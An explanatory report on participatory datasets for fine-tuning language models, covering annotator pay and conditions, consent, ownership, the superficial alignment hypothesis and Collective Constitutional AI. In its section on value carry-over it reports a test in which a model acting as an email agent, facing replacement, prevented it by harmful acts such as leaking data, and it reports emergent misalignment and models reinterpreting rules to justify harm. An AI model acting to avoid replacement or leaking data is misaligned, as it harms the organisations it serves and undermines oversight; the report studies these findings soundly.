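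The last recommendation from Hall and colleagues concerns what projects promise volunteers. Ambassadors had given people a strong reason to contribute by showing them how badly existing AI systems represented their food. Hall and colleagues warn that better data can't undo centuries of discrimination, and that it is troubling to tell volunteers to "participate or be excluded".

The study is good evidence of how much organising such a dataset takes, but weaker evidence of what contributors thought, because it relies on the reflections of nine organisers, who passed on contributors' comments. It also had no similar project without ambassadors for comparison.

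### A budget for 2,800 answers

The following budget is an illustration for a dataset about the size of NADA. All the times and rates are assumptions.

| Item | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 2,800 answers at 45 minutes each | 2,100 | $60 | $126,000 |
| Reviewing them at 15 minutes each | 700 | $60 | $42,000 |
| **Writing and review** | **2,800** | | **$168,000** |
| Training and pilot: 20 people for 10 hours | 200 | $60 | $12,000 |
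| Disputes over 140 answers: three people for 20 minutes each | 140 | $60 | $8,400 |
| Final test: 1,350 judgments at 5 minutes each | 112.5 | $60 | $6,750 |
| One organiser for a year | 1,800 | $40 | $72,000 |
| **Total before computing** | **5,052.5** | | **$267,150** |

Writing and review cost $60 per answer. The other items, mostly for the organiser, add nearly 60% to that. A project that needed ambassadors in several regions would cost more. The budget does not include a second round. Replacing one answer in ten after participants had tried the model would cost another $16,800.

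The estimate depends most on how long each answer takes to write. If the pilot showed that an answer takes 70 minutes instead of 45, the cost would rise by $70,000, and the team would need more money or have to accept fewer answers. Cutting review would be a poor way to save, since it costs only a quarter of the $168,000 and may be the only chance to catch a wrong dose.

Computing costs depend on the model's size and how much general data the team mixes with the new answers. The comparison version in step 8 roughly doubles these costs.

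### How the assumed rate compares with published pay

Published rates vary so much that the same 2,800 hours could cost a few thousand dollars or several hundred thousand. Figures often come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies professionals to AI developers. Its *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for all AI trainers at about $31 an hour in early 2026. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports a claimed average of $86 an hour for Mercor's own contractors, with advertised rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

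Mercor's figures for average pay vary. Its website has also given $90, while Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI, cites $111 from the company's page for experts and about $125 from its chief executive. The article lists advertised rates of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers.

Outside the expert market, pay can be far lower. Data work in Brazil pays less than $2 an hour on average, according to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026).

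| Hourly rate | Cost of 2,800 hours |
|---|---|
| Under $2: average in Brazil (Dias) | Under $5,600 |
| $31: average AI trainer (Mercor) | $86,800 |
| $60: assumed in the budget | $168,000 |
| $86: claimed average for Mercor's contractors (Angelo) | $240,800 |
| $110–250: advertised to doctors (Dagens PS) | $308,000–700,000 |

Pay depends on the platform as well as the profession. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, which uses the job board AITraining.jobs' own data for 4 December 2026, median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Both figures are for roles open to US residents. Advertised rates don't indicate how many hours of work a person will get.

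An hourly rate of $60 therefore seems reasonable for a mixed group but too low for one made up of doctors. The hospital could spend the same $168,000 on 1,400 hours at $90 for pharmacists and 1,400 hours at $30 for patients, which would be closer to market rates. But patients and pharmacists would review one another's drafts, and a patient paid a third as much might hesitate to send a pharmacist's answer back. Equal pay for the same task avoids this. The hospital should also check whether a fee could reduce a patient's welfare benefits.

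### Working conditions

A good hourly rate is worth less if the work can stop without notice. Vermes reports in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* that a recent PhD graduate applied through Mercor for a $55-an-hour role as a "philosophy intelligence analyst". Two weeks after her first project, a group message announced that the contract was ending. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started. Workers were not paid for tasks that ran over, and they had to compete for tasks because the project tripled its workforce.

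These are individual accounts, but surveys suggest that insecurity is common among US data workers. Vermes cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% had struggled to pay their bills, and 2025 research by a US union, the Communications Workers of America, in which 22% had experienced homelessness. People who are already poor may be more likely to take such work, so the second figure doesn't show that the pay caused the homelessness. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's report with the campaign group TechEquity, covers unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks, unclear evaluation standards and a lack of mental health protections.

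Participatory projects need mental health protections. People who test a model on suicide or domestic violence have to read its worst answers, and some projects ask them to write harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. Contributors who have experienced these things themselves may be at greater risk. The team should describe the material before anyone signs up, limit the hours spent on it, pay for counselling, and let people skip a topic without losing income.

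Secrecy makes poor conditions harder to challenge. Dias reports that platforms often don't name the client and require workers to sign non-disclosure agreements. An investigation by the Dutch research organisation SOMO nevertheless traced at least 30 data-work platforms to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Dias also describes African gig workers who unknowingly contributed to a project for a secret US military unit, and so had no chance to object to its purpose.

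Secrecy also prevents workers from receiving credit. In *Exploited Data Workers Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”* (Shaikh, 2026), a sociologist argues that AI companies deliberately make workers in the Global South invisible.

The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinational companies to protect data workers' wellbeing and be accountable for it. SOMO found that large technology companies can worsen conditions by cutting costs and setting tight deadlines, even when they don't employ the workers. This supports holding the client responsible as well as the platform.

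A hospital that hires annotators through a platform could apply this by putting conditions in its own contract:

- pay for training, waiting time and tasks that take longer than planned;
- notice before the work ends;
- an appeal before anyone withholds pay or closes an account;
- the right to know the client and the purpose, and to tell others about having done the work.

The hospital would still need to keep patients' details and unreleased test questions confidential, but it can do so without hiding who did the work or what it was for.

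### Consent and withdrawal

Under the consent form for World Wide Dishes, contributors could withdraw personally identifiable information, such as a name or email address, at any time and without giving a reason. Withdrawal was subject to "some limits". The organisers stored personal details separately and published the information about dishes anonymously, so they could remove a contributor's name without removing the dish.

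Withdrawing an answer is harder once a team has trained a model on it. Each demonstration slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and later demonstrations change the same parameters again. No part of the model contains just one nurse's answer, so the team can't delete it directly. The reliable remedy is to retrain the copy of the model saved before SFT without her answer. Machine unlearning methods try to cancel an example's influence without full retraining, but proving that they have removed all of it is difficult.

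A consent form should therefore explain what withdrawal means at each stage. Before training, the team can delete an answer along with its drafts, translations and preference pairs. After training, it can delete the same files and leave the answer out of the next version of the model, though the current model will keep whatever it learned from that answer. Once the team has published the dataset or the model, it can remove its own copy but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Data-protection law may give contributors further rights.

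The hospital could make a firmer promise by retraining on a fixed schedule, for example every six months, from a saved copy of the model from before SFT. A contributor who withdrew in March would then know that her answer would be out of the model by July. If an answer revealed something private about her or a relative, the hospital should take the model offline until it had dealt with the problem, rather than wait for the next retraining. Reviewers can prevent most such cases by removing identifying details from stories before training.

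### Who owns the answers?

Hall and colleagues write that the data in World Wide Dishes "belongs to those who added to it". They released the dataset under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others use it without asking each contributor. The two positions are compatible if ownership means credit and copyright, but not if it means control over every future use.

An open licence lets independent researchers examine the data and other communities build on them, but it also lets a company the contributors dislike train on their work. Hall and colleagues note that some participatory projects instead use restrictive licences, which assign ownership and set terms of use. These give contributors more control, but only if someone has the time and money to enforce them.

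For the medicines project, a patients' organisation could hold the rights and license the answers to the hospital for one named model. The hospital would need the organisation's permission to use the answers for anything else or to sell the model. This is easier to manage than getting 20 separate owners to agree, although the organisation would need its own rule for deciding on these requests. The contract should deal separately with copyright, permission for new uses, credit and any share of income, because a contributor may care much more about one than another.

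### What to record about people and decisions

Later users of the dataset need to know whose judgment it contains. For each answer, the team should record the writer's and reviewer's roles, their relevant training or lived experience, the language, the date, the version of the instructions and the method of writing. For the dataset as a whole, the team should describe how it recruited and paid people, and how many hours they worked.

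The team also needs to record its decisions, so that if the panel changes its rule on stopping medicines, someone can find the answers written under the old rule. It should keep a list of rejected prompts and answers with the reasons, since readers can't tell from a finished dataset what was left out. A short entry is enough: "Removed 12 June. Two pharmacists disagreed about the risk; no guideline found."

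Detailed records can identify contributors. In a group of 20, "kidney patient, aged 58, speaks Welsh" might describe only one person. The team can keep such details in a restricted file and publish only totals. It can still name contributors who want credit. World Wide Dishes listed those who had agreed to appear, with a separate section for ambassadors, and the organisers later added two ambassadors to their own team for their exceptional commitment.

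### Seed examples for synthetic data

Records matter even more when a language model expands a few human examples into a large dataset. Candello, Horesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collaborative Co-Design Practices for Supporting Synthetic Data Generation in Large Language Models* that published projects typically release their seed examples but could give more detail about the expertise and demographics of the people who created them.

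One pilot involved 20 people at a technology company, including scientists, engineers, interns and managers in four countries. In two one-hour online sessions, they wrote 94 questions and 40 pairs of answers as training data for small models that correct other models' harmful answers. Each pair had a harmful answer and an improved version. One question was whether men make better parents than women. The harmful answer said yes, because men earn more, and the improved version said that gender doesn't determine who will be a good parent.

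The researchers used 33 of the questions as seeds, from which a model generated 66,609 more, about 2,000 per seed. They judged 87.5% of the generated questions to be high quality, but only 33.3% of the 33,409 generated answers. Generating good questions may therefore be much easier than generating good answers.

The generated data resembled the seeds in topic, question type and answer length. Candello and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that seeds shape the data, but a model asked for questions might have written similar ones without them. Generating a second dataset from different seeds would show how much the seeds had contributed.

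Some participants struggled to tell an acceptable answer from a harmful one or to write with a single value in mind, such as fairness. Others were tired after switching between tasks. While discussing health questions, participants noticed that a prescription could be legal in one country and illegal in another. The researchers suggested treating countries and medicines as replaceable parts of a question. This would make the questions more varied, but a pharmacist would have to check each new combination because changing the medicine can make safe advice dangerous.

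The team should record who wrote each seed, why the team selected it, which model expanded it and which generated examples came from it. If a pharmacist later finds an outdated dose in a seed, the team can trace the generated answers that may repeat the mistake. If a writer withdraws, the team can also trace the answers generated from that writer's seeds.

### When annotators use language models

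Contributors may also use a language model to write their answers. Candello and colleagues allowed this in the workshop, but moderators later suggested leaving model-written answers out of the seeds. NADA's records identify the answers experts took unchanged from models, but not the model drafts they lightly edited.

Paying experts per sample, as Sencar and colleagues did, rewards speed and can encourage them to submit model-written answers. Pay can't fully explain NADA's model-written answers, since their share differed so much between the teams. Still, if the hospital paid $45 per answer and a careful one took 70 minutes, the writer would earn less than $39 an hour, while someone who pasted in a model's answer could earn several times as much. Hourly pay removes that incentive, although the team must then check that the hours are reasonable.

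A complete ban on model-written text would be hard to enforce because software can't reliably tell it from human writing. A false accusation can also be costly for the worker. Dagens PS mentions a worker who denied an accusation of cheating but lost access to an account with $3,000 in unpaid work.

The team could instead set rules according to what it wants from each contributor. Patients recruited for their experience should write or dictate an answer before they see a model's version, and could then use a model to correct the grammar. Pharmacists could start from a model's draft if their main job is to get the facts right. The platform should save both the draft and the final text, and label each answer as the contributor's own words, corrected for language, edited from a model's draft, or taken from a model unchanged. It should also record the model's name, because some providers restrict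 the use of their models' output for training.

The team can also use those labels to test whether the difference matters. It could train one version of the model on all the answers and another without the model-written ones, then ask patients to compare the two without knowing which is which.

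## How far can a small participatory dataset change a model?

Suppose the hospital has 2,800 good answers about medicines and trains a model on them. The model might answer questions about blood pressure tablets as a considerate pharmacist would, but answer questions about insulin as it did before the training. If a developer later trains it on mathematics and code, it might stop giving considerate answers about tablets too. In either case, the patients who wrote the answers would have changed the model much less than they thought.

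### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The worry that SFT changes only a model's manner goes back to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

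Researchers at Meta tested how far a small dataset can change a model by fine-tuning one with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. The workers rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts helped, but adding more similar examples did little.

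A patients' group can write 1,000 answers, but if the hypothesis is right, those answers may only improve how the model talks to patients. LIMA's safety results hint at this problem. Only 13 of its demonstrations showed how to refuse a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the user only implied that intent. Ten prompts are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits a model that has learned what an obviously bad request looks like.

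Careful selection may also matter less than LIMA's results suggested. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. LLM judges consistently preferred models trained on these examples to models trained on more elaborate selections. This result may only reflect a bias towards long answers in the judges, a possibility that also complicated the NADA trial.

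### What the later evidence adds

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a test of school maths, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time, because it favoured the LIMA copy's chatbot style even though most of its answers were wrong.

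When Raghavendra and colleagues varied the amount of training data, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. A team that judged its model only by tone could therefore stop after 100 answers, well before the model had learned to reason about a patient's circumstances.

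A more recent paper defends the hypothesis by making it more precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here *θ* is the model, *T* the task and *δ* the score to reach. *C* is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches this score when it can use the model. Nobody can compute this minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, and the length of each one is an upper limit on *C*. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these, a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of about 25,000 words of plain text, was enough for strong performance.

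The two papers are compatible, since reasoning can keep improving with more examples even if the total new information stays small. Neither paper tested values. A change that adds little information can still matter a great deal to a patient. The model can already write both "do not stop" and "you can stop, but this is the risk", so participants who choose between them add very little information. The hypothesis is a more serious objection when a good answer depends on something the model never learned, such as which local clinic can see the patient this week.

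### Do taught values carry over?

An unfamiliar case might be a new question on a familiar topic, a new topic, another language, or a conversation in which the patient keeps arguing. A model that handles one of these well may not handle the others. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought models' answers closer to the spread of human answers even on questions they had not trained on. It treats new topics and new tasks as separate tests.

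In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues examined how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. For each value, they generated up to 5,000 synthetic demonstrations and fine-tuned four base models on them. They also trained models with DPO on 49 of the values. An LLM judge then scored the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

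If *a* is how often a model sided with a value before training on a different one, and *a′* is how often it did so afterwards, their measure of carry-over is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \text{ if } a' \geq a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model chooses "prevent harm" in 60% of scenarios before training on "respect the patient's choice", and in 45% afterwards. *G* is then −0.15 divided by 0.60, or −0.25, so the training has reduced how often the model chooses "prevent harm" by a quarter.

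Training consistently strengthened the value the researchers targeted, but its effects on other values were hard to predict. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one changed the other. The best predictions used the models' activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) and reached 0.45. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. A panel that approves a principle therefore can't tell from its wording what else will change, and should see test results on values it never discussed.

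Demonstrations may carry over badly to new situations because they are consistent with more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before this, both models had gone through mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT in which developers continue next-token training on selected texts. One model's texts explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

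In a harder test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The SFT data contained only short, single-turn conversations. When mid-training on the documents came before SFT, harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. SFT without the documents, on answers that included the model's reasoning, left it at 48% and 14%. So values from short exchanges can carry over to long tasks, but the explanations in the documents helped a great deal. All the texts were synthetic, and with enough SFT data one model did nearly as well without the documents.

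NADA's demonstrations were in both Arabic and English, so its results don't show whether training in one language changes a model's answers in another. The hospital could test this separately by training on English answers alone and having Welsh-speaking patients question the model in Welsh.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Some of the clearest evidence that small datasets can change more than style comes from training that made models behave harmfully. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment.

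In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 SFT examples per dataset. Its strength varied greatly. A Llama model gave misaligned answers to 29.2% of the scored test questions after training on plausible but risky professional advice, and to 4.0% after training on insecure code. A dataset of number sequences with sinister associations did not produce the effect in any of the four models, although its designers had expected it to.

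In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training also leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to work out the subject of the training data. A thousand examples can clearly alter a model well beyond their own subject, but this doesn't show that a thousand good examples would improve it as broadly. The effects might differ because a model may already associate bad medical advice with a generally careless or malicious character, whereas a careful answer about tablets adds little to the helpful character it usually plays.

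The danger for a participatory project is confident errors. If the hospital skipped the pharmacists' review, well-meaning contributors could produce a dataset that resembles the risky-advice one. A few mistakes among 2,800 sound answers are a different case, which these trials did not measure. The team should still test its model on subjects unrelated to medicine before release.

### What survives later training

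SFT is probably a good stage for influencing values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained each model on either WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, or the synthetic Alpaca dataset. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. On immigration, WildChat raised one model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca made the same model more supportive of immigration.

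Preference training on two popular datasets then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small change to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed the same values. When they built pairs with opposite stances, DPO changed the model's stances strongly. Later training can therefore reverse stances learned in SFT if its data clearly favor the opposite ones.

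Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. When researchers applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions, the resulting models closely resembled the released ones on a range of safety tests. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Participants' answers are only part of the data a developer uses in supervised fine-tuning. NADA had a clear effect at about one example in a thousand, but general data can carry values too, as WildChat and Alpaca did. Removing examples that conflict with participants' answers may not be enough to fix this. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering out examples with unwanted properties often works surprisingly poorly.

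Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested the effect of later, unrelated training more directly. To teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion for animals, they trained one version on synthetic documents and another on questions and answers. They then trained both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. An LLM judge scored the models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

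| Unrelated examples | Taught through documents | Taught through questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the model trained on documents lost its large advantage over the model trained on questions and answers. The initial comparison was uneven, because the document model had trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model on 0.19 million. The question-and-answer model's score did not fall, but its 51.7% doesn't show that it retained what it first learned, because general practice at answering questions can also raise scores on this test. A third model trained only on the harmless examples would help show how much of the score came from that practice.

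Another of their comparisons was more hopeful. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans, whom those documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further instruction training. So the value may have partly survived that training, even though documents lost their advantage over questions and answers.

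Reinforcement learning on reasoning comes later still. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, a little SFT taught the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. The tasks had answers that a program could check. The result does not transfer directly to questions about values, such as whether a patient should accept a risk, because they have no such answers.

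### How much do people still write?

Google DeepMind does not break down Gemini's SFT data by author, so its finding shows how much influence SFT has but not how much of that influence comes from people. Published work on other models gives a better idea of which methods are combined than of their exact shares. Liu and colleagues describe synthetic data as a recent advance in shaping models' values, and Li and colleagues had models write their documents from a set of principles. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

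A single percentage would also be hard to interpret. If people wrote one example in a thousand, and each was a tenth as long as the average, they would have written only about one token in ten thousand. The percentage could also understate their influence, because it would leave out text that models generated from those people's seed examples or principles.

Participation is therefore more useful for some tasks than for others. Patients have little reason to write maths solutions that a program can check. They can instead write demonstrations for questions of value, write the rubrics that score answers in reinforcement learning, or explain the reasons behind the principles. Li and colleagues found that some models reinterpreted bare rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, this misuse fell from 20% to 2% when the training documents explained the values behind the rules, but only to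 12% when the documents added more detailed rules instead.

### Stories from the public

A proposal from 2026 would move participation to mid-training. Members of the public would write stories about how an AI system should behave in situations they know, and organisers would moderate and filter them. A developer would then train a model on the stories by next-token prediction, before SFT. The hope is that the model would learn to predict that an AI assistant acts like the ones in the stories, and that later demonstrations would reinforce this.

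Stories can include details that a choice between two answers leaves out. For example, a carer might describe an assistant that notices a patient is worried about money before it discusses their medication. Human authors might also write more varied stories than a model asked for thousands of similar ones, and a strong model may be less likely to discount their stories as artificial. If the model trained on these stories were open, communities could influence a system that anyone may use. These advantages are still conjectures because the proposal is only an outline.

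The closest experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), gives reason for caution. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents, including film plots and news articles, in which an AI chose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training.

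On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In realistic chats, the first two usually scored about the same, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that any text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in it behaved.

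Li and colleagues got much better results, but they used documents that explained a set of principles, followed by demonstrations of the same principles. Community stories might need similar support. A story about a considerate assistant doesn't state why the assistant was considerate, just as Dal Molin's story about the surgeon didn't mark which details mattered.

Collecting enough stories could be a problem too. A story of 500 words is about 670 tokens, so matching the 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues used would take about 61,000 stories, and matching OpenAI's 340 million would take half a million. At the earlier budget's rate of $45 for a story that takes 45 minutes to write, 61,000 stories would cost about $2.7 million before anyone reviewed them. A model could generate more stories from a smaller set, but that would lose some of the variety that was the reason to ask people.

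### The experiment that would decide it

A developer could find out where participation has the most lasting effect by adding the same participatory data at different stages of training and testing each version once all training is complete. The developer could use the hospital's 2,800 questions and answers, with identical text and the same number of passes through it each time.

| Version | When the developer adds the patients' data |
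|---|---|
| A | Never |
| B | In mid-training |
| C | In SFT, mixed with the general data |
| D | At the very end |
| E | Half in mid-training and half in SFT |

Everything else would stay the same, including the preference training and reinforcement learning. The developer should train each version several times, because two runs can differ by chance. It should also train a version of B on answers that follow the opposite rule about stopping medicines. If both versions of B raised the scores equally, as sometimes happened in OpenAI's trial, the gain would not come from the patients' values. Another version could replace the answers with stories of the same total length.

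Patients who had written none of the data would compare each version with A, without knowing which was which. They would ask new questions about tablets, then questions about insulin and antidepressants, then questions in another language. Finally, they would hold long conversations in which they kept pressing for a different answer. Pharmacists would check the facts, and the team would test separately for changes outside medicine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference, the team would need about 800 comparisons per version for each of the four kinds of test, each on a separate question. For four versions, that is 12,800 comparisons, which would cost about $64,000 at five minutes each and $60 an hour.

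If C beat A on tablets but not on insulin, the patients would have changed the model's answers on one topic without teaching it a wider principle. If only D kept its advantage, the patients would need the developer to agree to add their data again at the end of every update. If B or E had a lasting advantage on unfamiliar questions, that would justify involving the public before SFT, although far fewer organisations have the models and computing power to do so at that stage.

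## Does participation build trust or share power?

If the model still gives the patients' answers after all the later training, the hospital might say on its website that patients helped to write them. Readers may well find that reassuring, but they couldn't tell from it whether the answers are safe, or whether the patients could have stopped the hospital from changing them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

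Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model. Trustworthiness depends on whether the model's answers are sound and whether the people who run it correct those that aren't. A patient can trust a model that gives dangerous advice or distrust one that gives good advice. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that increasing trust is a poor aim in itself, because people should trust only what deserves it.

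The patients who wrote the answers can base their trust on how the hospital dealt with their objections, while patients who only read about the panel on the website have only the hospital's word. If staff kept overruling a panel member, she may trust the model less than she did at the start.

The best-known study of participants is probably *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee's team. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers built a model of each person's priorities. The models ranked the possible recipients for each donation, and a voting rule combined the rankings. Participants came to see the procedure as fairer and to understand algorithms better. But the study was small and had no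 randomly chosen comparison group that used the same system without having helped to build it. It also dealt with allocating food, which is very different from a chatbot's answers.

Work on language models offers less evidence. In the trial of the moral graph, most participants felt well represented, but they were judging a process that had not yet produced a model. In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Participatory Governance Framework for Culturally Adaptive LLM Personalization*, Mukamakuza and Kato propose a system controlled by community panels and report that it raises community satisfaction from 52% to 87%. Those figures come from simulations, and the results in their chart on trust are labelled hypothetical, so neither is evidence of how real communities would respond.

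None of this concerns SFT. NADA, PALMS, OpenAssistant and Aya tested data or answers but did not compare people's trust with and without participation.

A fairly cheap experiment could begin to fill the gap. Everyone would see the same answers from an invented hospital's chatbot, some right and some wrong. One group would first read that patients had set the chatbot's rules, another that the hospital had consulted patients but kept the final say, and a third nothing about patients. Suppose the third group accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, while the first group accepts 80% and 50%. Reading that patients set the rules has then increased trust but made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the difference in acceptance has fallen from 40 points to 30. If the first two groups respond alike, the public doesn't distinguish between consultation and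 control, and a developer could gain the same trust without giving up any control. About 390 people per group, each judging one answer, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%.

### How Anthropic turned public votes into principles

It is easier to investigate whether participants hold any power, because two large developers have published accounts of what they did with public input. The more detailed account, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, is *Collective Constitutional AI*. In it, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

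They recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the United States population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools could not balance it by race. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements. Most of the moderation rules excluded duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Models that can send emails now have a way,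 so a statement that looked irrelevant in 2023 would be one of the more important ones today.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *s* is a statement and *G* is the set of opinion groups, which software finds by clustering people who vote alike. *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with *s*. The formula multiplies these probabilities across all the groups, so strong opposition in any one group gives a statement a low overall score. The software found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

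The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would score 0.665 and fail, even though about 86% of all participants supported it.

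*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) supports the openness of written principles but criticizes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. The rule was much stricter than that, as the arithmetic shows, but the objection still holds for minorities that the clustering doesn't detect. Suppose a tenth of each group has a disability and opposes a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement passes. A patients' panel using this method would need to check separately how people with kidney disease, for example, had voted.

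The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They made these edits by hand, with two or three people working independently and then resolving their disagreements.

### What the public's principles changed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

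Huang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by using Constitutional AI to train two models that differed only in their constitution. Participants wrote no demonstrations, and a model used their principles to choose between two answers, so the experiment is closer to preference training than to SFT.

The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the Public model and 72.4% for the Standard one) and on school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information. Disability was among the categories with the largest improvements, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

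Separately recruited paid raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, they preferred the Standard model by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

Some answers did differ. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. On political questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, following participants' request for impartiality made the model less representative of their views.

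The experiment therefore shows that public principles can change a model without harming its general abilities, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model follows those principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If the public had approved both "prevent harm" and "respect the patient's choice", nobody would have asked people which should come first for the blood pressure tablets.

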